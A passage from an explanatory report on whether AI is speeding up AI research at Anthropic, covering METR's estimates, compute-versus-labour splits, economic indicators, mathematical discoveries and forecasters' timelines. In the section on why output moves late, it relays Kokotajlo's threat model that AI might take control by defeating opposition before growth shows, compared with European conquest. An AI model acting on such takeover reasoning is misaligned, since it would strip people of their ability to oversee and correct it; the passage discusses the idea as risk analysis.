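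K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K.

On a logarithmic scale, labour supplies 55% of the gain and compute 45%. METR credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, reports the result of applying the split to that 80%. AI labour accounts for 44% of the acceleration (0.8 × 0.55) and experiment compute for 36% (0.8 × 0.45), leaving 20% unexplained.

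With the same assumption, Cotra's calculation requires a much smaller uplift at the start. The table shows how much labour must increase for a given speed-up in software.

| Speed-up in software | Equal weights, compute on its old path | Weights of 0.55 and 0.45, compute on its old path | Compute grows with labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3.5 | 2 |
| 2.5 | 6.3 | 5.3 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 9 | 7.4 | 3 |

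Doubling the last column to account for harder ideas, as before, gives an uplift of four to six by October. That would fit METR's result about as well as an uplift of ten would, and it is easier to reconcile with Kwa's estimate for the spring.

The weakest part of Tadepalli's argument is its assumption that each chip costs the same however many Anthropic uses. To get more chips for experiments, Anthropic has to buy them or take them from training and customers, and each extra chip may cost more than the last. He calculates that AI would account for 80% of the combined gain if this cost rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling of experiment compute. The same split would follow if, after a year, Anthropic had made less than a third of the ideal increase in experiment compute. He finds it hard to believe that a company that must think about its chips constantly would fall that far short.

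Other changes help his case. Staff seem to cost developers less than experiment compute does, which suggests that the true weight on labour is below 0.55. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for two-thirds of research spending. If compute is given that weight, AI labour's part of the acceleration falls to about 27%. Anthropic's researchers also describe a shortage of the kind he expects. One told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to code and now try far more ideas. Another described being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute".

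Spending figures can't yet confirm that experiment compute grew faster than before. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Steady fourfold growth continues the earlier trend, so it can't explain an acceleration. If experiment compute had also been growing fourfold a year, a further 2.5-fold rise within a year would have meant tenfold growth. Anthropic could have achieved some of this by moving chips from other uses, but total spending doesn't show whether it did.

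Tadepalli accepts that METR may also have meant AI's share to include the effects of the extra chips. Without AI, Anthropic would have had little use for those chips, because nobody would have had time to write the experiments. If Anthropic added the chips because of AI, it makes sense to credit AI with their effects.

Acceleration is not software-only if each gain in labour needs a matching increase in chips. This matters for a forecast because such a loop can run only as fast as Anthropic can buy chips or take them from other uses, and eventually there will be none left to take. METR found no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the next twelve months, which Tadepalli interprets as a sign that Anthropic can keep adding compute.

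### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

Since July 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the company's safety measures to what its models can do, has included a test of whether AI has greatly sped up progress. According to Cotra's summary, the test requires that Anthropic observe or expect overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. It also requires that the acceleration plausibly result from AI automating that research, rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

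Anthropic stated in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic had already met it.

METR's estimate that progress has roughly doubled in speed supports her view but doesn't establish it. METR compared the past year with Anthropic's average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research. If Anthropic's models had once improved by 18 points a year for a sustained period, 29 points a year would be only 1.6 times as fast. On the other hand, the company only has to expect a doubling, so it could meet the condition before any index showed one.

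The second condition is easy to meet because AI only has to be a plausible cause. METR's guess of 80% would satisfy it. A stricter condition would require AI by itself to have doubled the pace, but *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates that METR's figures imply only a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Crediting AI with 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives nearly the same result (2^0.8, or 1.74). Using Tadepalli's 44% instead gives 1.36.

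Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI below the twofold threshold, but Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said that an overall speed-up above two seemed plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

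A factor of 1.97 is close enough to two to fit METR's view that Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold by mid-July. Chan and Huamani quote METR's broader criticism that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". This seems fair, because the difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in any such measurement, and a reader told only that the factor was below two could have imagined 1.2.

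The threshold is at least based on the right quantity, the pace of progress, so it can detect substantial acceleration before full automation. METR (2026) had found that possibility missing from Anthropic's February risk report. But no current index is precise enough to tell a speed-up of 1.8 from one of 2.2, so the company has to judge whether it has crossed the threshold.

### One doubling or the start of compounding

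A doubled pace at Anthropic could come from a one-time gain, such as reasoning training or a larger model, or from the early stages of a loop in which each improvement speeds up the next. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis. Such a loop is possible if there is no bottleneck, but that isn't evidence that one has begun.

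The capability index will eventually help distinguish these futures. The table shows how many points the index would gain from October 2026, starting from a pace of 29 points a year. The pace halves over the year in the fading case and doubles in the compounding case.

| What happens next | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gain was a jump, and the old pace of 15 points a year returns | 3.8 | 7.5 | 15 |
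| The speed-up fades | 6.7 | 12.3 | 20.9 |
| The doubled pace continues | 7.3 | 14.5 | 29 |
| The speed-up compounds | 7.9 | 17.3 | 41.8 |

After three months, compounding progress and a steady doubled pace differ by less than one point. In METR's data, dprkay found gaps of 1.6 to 1.7 points between models with the same date, probably versions of a single model. The difference would therefore be too small to detect in January 2027 and only about three points in April. A return to the old pace would be detectable sooner.

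The index also needs to be read alongside research uplift because, by Cotra's reasoning, uplift has to keep rising just to maintain the doubled pace. If staff became twice as productive over the next year but models improved no faster than now, the extra help from AI would only be offsetting the greater difficulty of the problems. If uplift stopped rising, the pace should start to fall. For progress to compound, uplift has to grow faster than the difficulty of the problems, so that both uplift and the pace of progress increase.

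Regular figures on compute would help separate AI's contribution from that of extra chips. Anthropic proposes that developers report how they allocate compute, how much of their research AI performs, and how well they oversee AI agents. It published a snapshot in September, but only a series could show whether experiment compute has grown faster than before. If the pace of progress kept rising while experiment compute grew as it had before, the case for a loop driven by software would be much stronger. Tadepalli's account would be much better supported if the pace rose only when experiment compute did.

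Progress at other developers could help show whether AI assistance or reasoning training doubled the pace at Anthropic. OpenAI's models began improving faster in 2024, before coding agents could have helped much, and its staff now use agents heavily. If AI assistance caused Anthropic's speedup, OpenAI's progress should speed up again, and Google's should follow as people direct less of the work. If reasoning training was the cause, all three should continue at about their present pace.

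## What economic data say about the order of events

Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before. If a research speed-up comes before broad economic effects, any large change in the economy should come after that date. US data only partly fit this prediction. By October 2025, spending on AI and the revenue of AI companies were already rising very fast, and young workers in jobs exposed to AI had been falling behind for more than two years. Only total output and productivity match the prediction, with no clear break so far.

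### Four signals and their dates

| Signal | Latest US figure | Before October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | Spending on computers and related equipment grew at a 37.4% annual rate in July–September 2026 | Anthropic's compute spending had grown about fourfold a year since 2023 |
| AI company revenue | Anthropic's was $17 billion in July–September 2026, 12 times as much as a year earlier | Leading developers' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 |
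| Employment | Young workers in exposed jobs were 19% behind their peers in June 2026 | They were 15% behind in July 2025 |
| Productivity | Output per hour rose 2.4% in the year to July–September 2026 | It had risen about 2.3% a year since late 2019 |

Investment affects national output most directly, because building a data centre counts as output whether or not anyone finds a good use for it. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reports that business investment outside housing grew at a 12.7% annual rate in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020. The net effect on output is smaller, because statisticians subtract imports and many of the chips come from abroad. A $100 billion data centre with $60 billion of imported chips would add only $40 billion to output. Rainey also says data centres crowded out home building, which fell 3.3%, but Wiseman (2026),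 in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, attributes the fall to high mortgage rates.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) tracked employment using payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. Total employment in their sample rose about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, it fell about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10% in the rest, a relative decline of about 19% in the exposed occupations (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more.

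Most of this gap opened before the research speed-up. It widened by an average of nearly half a percentage point a month up to July 2025, and by a little over a third of a point a month afterwards. It is also unclear how much of the gap AI caused. The gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for education, some of the diverging trends began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap. But the losses are mainly in jobs where people use AI to automate tasks, and the gap kept growing long after interest rates peaked. If AI is responsible, it hurt one group of workers before it measurably sped up AI research, but harm to one group is far from a broad economic effect.

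US productivity growth was high in one quarter but ordinary over the full year. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' December release, *Productivity and Costs* (BLS, 2026), output per hour grew at a 4.9% annual rate in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020. Growth over the full year was 2.4%, close to the 2.2% average since 1947, so the three quarters before must have averaged only about 1.6%. Growth in total output is just as erratic. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, charts growth of 4% in the second quarter of 2025, before the research speed-up, and 0.2% in the fourth, just after it began.

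Two other BLS figures are less ordinary. Productivity at companies outside finance rose 5% over the year, and workers' share of output fell to 52.7%, the lowest since records began in 1947. Automation would produce both changes, but workers' share has been falling for a long time, and one year of strong corporate productivity could easily have another cause.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, also called the Transformation Tracker, follows twelve such indicators. For each, the lab simulates its probable values if it had stayed around its 2010 level, with its usual ups and downs. A one-year average above 95% of the simulations counts as strong evidence of transformation, and one above 80% to 95% of them counts as mild evidence. In the July 2026 update, two indicators gave strong evidence, four gave mild evidence and six were neutral, including output and productivity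 growth. The lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation".

The two strong ratings are for capital's share of income and for software and R&D as a share of business assets. Both were rising long before modern AI, and the method is designed to count a trend that persists after 2010 as evidence, so the ratings provide little evidence about whether anything changed in 2025. The tracker is also slow to respond because it uses a one-year average. If growth jumped from 2% to 4% and stayed there, the average would be 2.5% after one quarter and would reach 4% only after a full year.

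### Whether the money came first

Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of the leading AI developers, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of 8-fold a year in early 2026. At that point, Todd thought AI was making overall AI progress only about 1.2 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Revenue was therefore growing rapidly well before AI was speeding up research much.

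Much of the faster revenue growth since 2024, which seems to have accompanied the research speed-up, comes from a change in the mix of companies. OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. Suppose OpenAI starts with 90% of the total and grows 3.5-fold every year, while Anthropic starts with 10% and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, even though neither company's growth rate has changed.

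Looking at Anthropic alone is more informative, since METR measured the research speed-up there. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports revenue of $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. This twelvefold growth was only slightly faster than the earlier tenfold, while the company's models improved almost twice as fast as before. But companies usually grow more slowly as they get bigger, so Anthropic may have needed faster progress just to maintain its old growth rate. Quarterly growth has since slowed from 144% to 47%, and four quarters at 47% would be less than fivefold growth.

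Revenue could become a worse guide to research as the feedback loop gets stronger, because chips that a developer uses for its own research can't serve customers. Anthropic was already paying high prices for short-term computing power in the third quarter, and gave them as the main reason for its operating loss of $567 million. If research became valuable enough, a company in that position might choose to sell less. Price cuts also hide some of the growth in use. Nolan reports that price cuts and contractual discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters, and that revenue would have grown by about 52% without them.

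Investment comes early for a different reason. It depends on what companies expect. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, or 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, mostly on computing power and infrastructure. This makes sense only if AI becomes much more valuable, but the commitment would be just as large if Anthropic were wrong about that. A forecaster who treats the investment boom as evidence for transformative AI is therefore relying partly on other people's forecasts.

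The price of computing power may be a better early signal. The rental price of a given chip used to fall about 30% a year, but Todd found that prices had risen 30% in four months. An H100 chip cost about $2 an hour to rent and could run roughly ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5. If AI could fully replace office staff who earn $50 an hour, companies would pay far more than $2 an hour for the chip, and the price could rise within weeks. A shortage of new chips would also raise prices, so the signal is hard to interpret without supply figures.

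AI revenue and investment began growing rapidly before the research speed-up and kept growing alongside it. Neither is a broad economic effect yet. At the latest rate, Anthropic's sales come to about $68 billion a year, including sales to its many customers abroad, which is equal to around 0.2% of US output.

### Why output moves late

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, argues that faster growth in world output would come too late to be a useful warning. He is most concerned with the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Faster growth and the point of no return would both result from AI's abilities, but perhaps from different ones and after different delays. AI has to spread through much of the economy to speed up growth, but it might only have to defeat whoever opposes it to take control.

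Kokotajlo's historical example is European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, but world output didn't start growing much faster until around 1850. Anyone who had waited for growth to pick up would have missed the shift in power. Kokotajlo doesn't consider the argument conclusive, and accepts that faster growth might come first. The argument also doesn't establish that research uplift would give an earlier warning, which depends on the separate point that a few companies can change how they work faster than a whole economy can.

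Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects output to accelerate before the point of no return. According to Kokotajlo, Christiano's reason is that AI products take much less time to develop than earlier inventions did, so companies could put each generation to use before a much better one arrived. Anthropic's twelvefold growth in a year gives this some support, because it shows that customers can adopt new models quickly. But using a model well takes more than buying it, and the gains take longer to reach national statistics for several reasons.

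Adoption takes time, which spreads AI's effect on productivity over years. Suppose AI halves the time needed for a fifth of a company's work, raising the company's productivity by 11%. If companies that produce another tenth of national output adopt it each year, national productivity grows about 1.1 percentage points faster for ten years. That would be a major economic event, but in its first year it would be hard to tell apart from the swings in the quarterly figures.

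Companies also have to reorganise. The economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt describe how technologies with many uses, such as the steam engine and the computer, can lower output at first while businesses pay to restructure around them. A firm that spends six months retraining staff and rewriting its procedures has higher costs straight away but doesn't produce more until later. Weak productivity could therefore mean either that AI isn't useful or that companies are still preparing to use it.

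Growth is also hard to measure. The government first estimated third-quarter growth at 3.4% and raised it to 4.3% within a month, a revision almost as large as the effect in the example above. National accounts also tend to value a company's in-house research at what it cost, so if AI lets a developer do ten times as much research on the same budget, its measured research output hardly changes. Research uplift could therefore be enormous before it appeared in GDP, even in the industry where it was happening.

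### The case for broad automation first

In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (Epoch AI, March 2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that AI will automate a large share of ordinary work before it can fully automate research. If they are right, most people will notice AI's economic effects well before any intelligence explosion.

Erdil and Barnett first argue that R&D contributes little to growth. US output per hour grew about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. By official estimates, company-funded R&D contributed 0.2 percentage points of this, which Erdil and Barnett double to include public research. R&D then accounts for about a fifth of the growth, while more capital per worker accounts for about half.

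They also compare the gains from automating research with those from automating labour in general. A 1% increase in labour raises output by about 0.6%, which they put at roughly five times the effect of a 1% increase in R&D. On these figures, doubling the economy's labour would raise output by 52% (2^0.6 = 1.52), while doubling its R&D would raise it by about 9% (2^0.12 = 1.09). Even if R&D were responsible for all growth in efficiency, doubling it would raise output by only about 23%. Companies also have less reason to automate research than other work, because much of the benefit goes to others.

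They accept that AI research could be an exception because it might speed itself up, but they expect a shortage of compute for experiments to stop this early. If labour replaces compute no more easily than it replaces machinery in US manufacturing, where the elasticity of substitution is about 0.7, software-only acceleration ends before efficiency rises tenfold. They add that programmers have been automating parts of their own work for decades without setting off an explosion.

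Their last argument is that research takes a wider range of skills than it seems. Of 14 tasks in a medical scientist's job, they judged that six needed only abstract reasoning, and just one of those six was among the five most important tasks. The other four involved things like handling samples, running equipment and directing long studies. They say that by the time AI can do all of this, it will already be able to do many jobs that are more routine.

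The point about economic value could be correct without changing the order of events, because an industry can be a small part of the economy and still change first. The order depends on the range of skills the work requires, and medical science is a poor guide to AI research, which needs no tissue samples or safety procedures for toxic materials. But AI research does need long projects and good judgement, and this part of the argument has held up well, since tests of research judgement suggest that AI is still weak at both.

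*Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives two reasons to expect early automation of research even so. AI that can replace office staff may be expensive to run at first, so companies will use it where salaries are highest. An AI worker that costs $100 an hour would save money if it replaced a researcher who costs $300, but not a clerk who costs $30. Research also depends more on the best ideas than on avoiding mistakes, so an unreliable but occasionally brilliant AI would be useful there long before anyone let it perform surgery. The salary argument seems stronger, and it is compatible with Erdil and Barnett's figures. They estimate that the total wage bill is about 20 times larger outside research, so most of the money is eventually in automating other work, but high salaries can still make research worth automating first.

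Developers might also neglect tasks outside AI research on purpose. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* predicts a year or two in which public models do worse than they could at those tasks, because the best staff are working on skills that speed up research. Automation would then reach teachers and novelists more abruptly than researchers. Erdil and Barnett expect the opposite, since ordinary office work is the more profitable market. A company with hundreds of billions of dollars in computing bills can't ignore paying customers for long, so developers will probably have to work on both.

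The evidence since March 2025 mostly favours the view that AI changes AI research before it changes the wider economy. By August 2026, AI led about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development work, while total employment in the payroll data was still growing. But Erdil and Barnett were writing about full automation of research, which hasn't happened. AI could speed up research first, then automate ordinary jobs on a large scale, and fully automate research only after that. In that case the speed-up would still have given early warning, but the economy would have changed without an intelligence explosion, and much of the later progress could come from chips that a richer economy paid for.

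### Slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that even very capable AI would change the economy quickly. They distinguish inventing a method from building products on it and from the spread of those products, which is limited by how fast people and institutions change their habits. Their best-known example is electricity. Factories took nearly 40 years to get much benefit from it, because owners had to redesign whole buildings and production lines instead of just replacing the steam engine.

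Slow adoption supports the claim that the research speed-up comes first, because AI developers can reorganise faster than almost anyone else. But it weakens the claim that the speed-up predicts a transformation soon. Suppose the necessary AI is five years away at the old pace and the economy then needs 20 years to adopt it. Doubling the pace of AI progress shortens the wait from 25 years to 22.5, or by 10%. If adoption takes only three years, the same doubling shortens the wait from eight years to 5.5, or by about 31%. A forecaster who expects slow adoption should therefore give the research speed-up much less weight, even if they agree that it comes first.

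One reply is that better AI might speed up its own adoption. An AI able to do a whole office job could fit into an existing company much as a new employee does, and could help rewrite the company's procedures, whereas electric motors couldn't help redesign factories. This is plausible for digital work, but much less so where a regulator has to approve each use or the work needs new machines. New companies built around AI could also replace old ones that are slow to change, although they too would need customers, permits and premises.

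Another reply, based on Kokotajlo's argument, is that some of AI's most serious effects might not need wide adoption. That matters a great deal for risk, but it doesn't defend a forecast of economic change. Narayanan and Kapoor's point is a serious challenge to any estimate that puts only a short time between a research speed-up and an economic transformation.

### Discoveries outside AI companies

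If AI is going to transform the economy through science and technology, discoveries outside AI companies should speed up before output does. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush, plots discoveries in software security, mathematics and algorithms from public records up to August, and checks whether the pace changed around January 2026. AI agents collected and analysed the data, so some errors probably remain.

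Security flaws gave the clearest result. The last column assumes that each project's rate stays the same for the rest of 2026.

| Software | Flaws disclosed in 2025 | Flaws disclosed in 2026 | Yearly rate relative to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL (transfers data) | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times |
| OpenSSL (encrypts data) | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times |
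| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times |

These counts overstate the practical effect. Most of the new cURL flaws were minor, and only 1.3% of Microsoft's had any record of AI involvement, though developers may not always record it. METR also cites figures from the security company VulnCheck showing that the number of known flaws rose 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number that attackers were known to have used rose only 10%. This is a small example of discoveries growing much faster than their effects so far, but attacks can come months or years after a disclosure, so the second figure may catch up.

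The number of new papers in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, roughly doubled from 377 in January to 743 in July. A count of papers doesn't measure their quality, so METR also checked lists of famous open problems. AI had helped resolve three of these during 2026, which Cunningham and Rush considered weak evidence of acceleration because such problems are so rarely solved.

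They found no clear acceleration in algorithms. Their seven series included the training time of a small language model, the strength of a chess program and the speed of commercial software for planning problems. The chess program, Stockfish, has gained about 50 rating points a year from better software since 2013, and that rate hasn't changed recently. The data on planning software ended in 2025, so they couldn't show an effect from 2026 models.

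This is the most awkward result for the argument, since making algorithms more efficient is close to what AI developers do in their own research. METR suggests that developers may keep their best discoveries secret, that some problems may suit AI less well, and that people may spend far less on AI for chess programs than for security. Differences in spending seem likely to be part of the explanation, because few public projects could afford the hundreds of dollars a day that a typical OpenAI researcher spends on agents. In that case, AI could speed up research at AI developers long before it did so elsewhere, which fits the claim about order. But each field would then need cheaper AI, or more money to spend on it, before discoveries there sped up.

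Later results have made the case for mathematics much stronger. In November 2026 AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. On 24 November OpenAI released an algorithm, found by AI, that solves an open problem in linear programming, a widely used method for dividing limited resources. The number of arithmetic steps it takes doesn't depend on how many digits the input numbers have. The researcher Sophie Huiberts considers the problem one of the two big open problems in optimisation.

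Both problems were on a list of 18 that the mathematician Stephen Smale drew up in 1998. Including an earlier counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, AI has helped resolve three of them in one year. By METR's count, mathematicians had resolved four before that. This is hard to dismiss as chance or a flood of minor papers.

These results still don't connect faster research to faster economic growth. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis has no obvious commercial use. Even the linear programming result may not help airlines compute their schedules faster, because it is a guarantee about the hardest cases and existing software already solves most practical ones quickly. Researchers can also check a mathematical answer without building anything. Faster progress in drugs, batteries or materials would be much better evidence that the speed-up is spreading towards the economy, but for most work in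 those fields, researchers have no single measure of progress they could use to detect it.

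## How forecasters use research uplift as a signal

In 2025, before the pace of progress at Anthropic changed, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 18 people what they would conclude if AI became good at AI research. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, published that August, describes the results. Eight were "experts" with some experience of forecasting AI, and five of these also had a relevant graduate degree or had done machine-learning research. The other ten were superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records on general forecasting questions.

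### The 2025 pilot

Participants estimated the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow as much as it had in the six years from the start of 2018, which would make progress three times as fast on average. A boom in chip purchases could also meet this definition, but both groups thought that unlikely. Participants then estimated this chance again, assuming that AI had achieved certain results by 2027.

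| Event | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| Progress becomes three times as fast | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI beats human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of four extreme effects on society | over 18% | under 0.5% |

Another hypothetical result was a better-than-human score on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take people about a day. It hardly changed the forecasts, because many participants already expected AI to reach that score by 2027. A third hypothetical result was a panel of experts agreeing that AI could replace human researchers. The pilot's experts thought a threefold speed-up would then be more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

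The month-long projects brought the two groups close to agreement about when AI research would speed up, mainly because the superforecasters more than doubled their median. The groups stayed far apart on the social effects, including extreme events such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. When asked to suppose that progress had become three or even ten times as fast, both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions. This still left a large gap, because tripling 20% gives 60%, while tripling 0.3% gives less than 1%. The experts mostly took a threefold speed-up to mean that AI could do nearly everything people can. The superforecasters were split on that, and expected physical barriers and human intervention to limit the effects.

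The sample is too small to show that experts in general would say 20% and superforecasters 8%. Even if METR had drawn the eight experts at random, a 93% confidence interval for their median would run from the second-lowest answer to the second-highest. METR notes that participants differed by orders of magnitude on several questions. The gap on social effects is large enough to be a real difference between these two groups. It may partly reflect who becomes an AI forecaster, since people who expect little from AI have less reason to spend years predicting it.

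### From milestones to dates

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses research uplift to forecast dates. Its best-known work is *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which companies race to build superintelligence and succeed in December 2027. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explain the model behind the scenario. They list four AI milestones and estimate how many times faster software would improve with AI at each milestone than with people alone. They also estimate how long people alone would need to get from one milestone to the next.

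| Milestone | Speed of software progress | Time people alone would need to reach the next milestone | Projected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 times | 4 years | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 times | 19 years | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 times | 95 years | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence | 2,000 times | – | April 2028 |

The speed rises gradually between milestones. If it grows from m₀ to m₁ by a constant percentage for each unit of progress, work that would take people H years takes

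H × (1/m₀ − 1/m₁) / ln(m₁/m₀) years.

For the first step, H is 4 and the speed rises from 5 to 25, which gives about 0.4 years, or just under five months. The project's simulation gives a slightly shorter time, partly because it includes a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher.

These speeds are based on judgment rather than data. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times as fast, then judge that waiting for experiments and deciding what to try next would reduce the overall gain to about fivefold. The figure of 25 comes mainly from asking AI researchers about imaginary situations. If the speeds were half as high, each step would take twice as long. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge how much depends on intuition, and their 80% interval for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

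By August 2026 the project had a more direct way to use uplift. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast when AI will become an "automated coder". At that point, the leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Let U be the present coding uplift, U* the uplift of an automated coder and D the time in which U − 1 doubles. The wait is then

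D × log₂[(U* − 1)/(U − 1)].

Kokotajlo's central values were U = 2, U* = 20 and D = 5 months. U − 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder arrives in May 2028.

The date this method gives is very sensitive to errors in measuring uplift. If the true uplift in August was 4, as Anthropic's staff had reported in the spring, the date moves to September 2027. If it was 1.2, close to METR's results from late 2025, the date moves to May 2029. These dates are 20 months apart, even though all three calculations assume the same rate of growth.

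### How the projections have fared

The project's view of early uplift has changed direction twice. In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model had, in large part because the new model predicted less help from AI before that point. Coding agents then improved faster than the group expected. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, his median was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030, a range of more than two years among three people who shared a model.

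The AI 2027 scenario has a mixed record. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that its quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, later revised to 75%. A critic quoted on the blog Second Thoughts objected that this average relied heavily on benchmark scores and data-centre construction. By the project's own estimate, research uplift had reached only 17% of the predicted level. The project's side replied that developers' revenue had since exceeded the scenario's prediction.

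METR's finding in November that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled reversed the earlier assessment of uplift. Lifland and colleagues calculate that a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Such a large change within a year is probably due partly to measurement and partly to better models, since the November figure comes from a single company.

On other measures, real AI progress remains far behind the scenario. Naam estimates that the tasks AI could complete with 80% reliability in *AI 2027* were more than 110 times as long as those it could complete inside OpenAI and Google. He also finds that the length of the tasks OpenAI's AI could complete grew much more slowly between June and October than the scenario predicts. If both comparisons are roughly right, the speed-up arrived without the long stretches of independent work that were supposed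 to produce it. In that case, either partial help from AI is more valuable than it was in the model, or something else caused more of the speed-up than METR thinks.

### Revisions after METR's assessment

Most forecasters had expected much less. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration either. Even the AI Futures Project's most aggressive forecast, made less than three months earlier, put the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 times below 4%.

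Lifland and colleagues responded with much earlier dates. In August Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. In November all the group's forecasters thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all office work would exist before 2028.

They reached these dates by several methods. Extending recent trends in AI's research judgement gives July or September 2027, extending the automation levels that Anthropic published gives late 2027, and extending staff reports of uplift gives mid-2028. All of these methods draw heavily on evidence from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker support than it would be if they were independent. If reasoning training caused a temporary jump there, several of the estimates would be too early for the same reason.

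The earliest date, February 2027, comes from the project's full model. The group kept only the simulated futures in which AI's contribution matched METR's estimate. But the model had given such futures a very low probability, and in the typical one AI already had the research judgement of a median researcher by September 2026. That fits poorly with tests in which AI models were worse than experienced researchers at judging research proposals. The model also failed to predict the present, so its forecasts for the next few months are doubtful even after this correction. The group says it could not reach strong conclusions about why the model was wrong.

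In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) became much more confident that AI research will soon be fully automated, but only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion will follow. Anthropic's AI seems to have added more research labour than he expected for its gain in capability, which suggests that this link in the feedback loop is stronger than he thought. He learned much less about whether the compute available for experiments will limit what that labour can achieve. If METR is right that AI caused most of the speed-up, the doubled pace is evidence against the most extreme view, that extra labour barely helps unless compute grows faster too. But progress could still level off at several times today's pace.

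Davidson adds that the result is informative even if AI added little labour. In that case, research effort must have produced more progress than he thought, unless hiring or experiment compute also sped up. That exception matters because an Anthropic researcher named hiring as the main cause of the early speed-up, and Tadepalli argues that experiment compute grew faster too. nostalgebraist suspects that the speed-up came from reasoning training instead.

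Mowshowitz was not surprised, and argues that anyone making a large revision had been wrong to discount what developers' staff were saying. He points out that Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks earlier, had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. This is a fair point about 2026, but developers have often based their statements about uplift on surveys with serious flaws, so outsiders had good reason to be cautious.

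Forecasters have also overestimated how fast AI would progress. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled finding reasonably good arguments that progress in 2025 could be very fast, and that time horizons might perhaps reach eight hours by August. By then, time horizons were doubling about 50% faster than they had historically, but there had been no very large jump.

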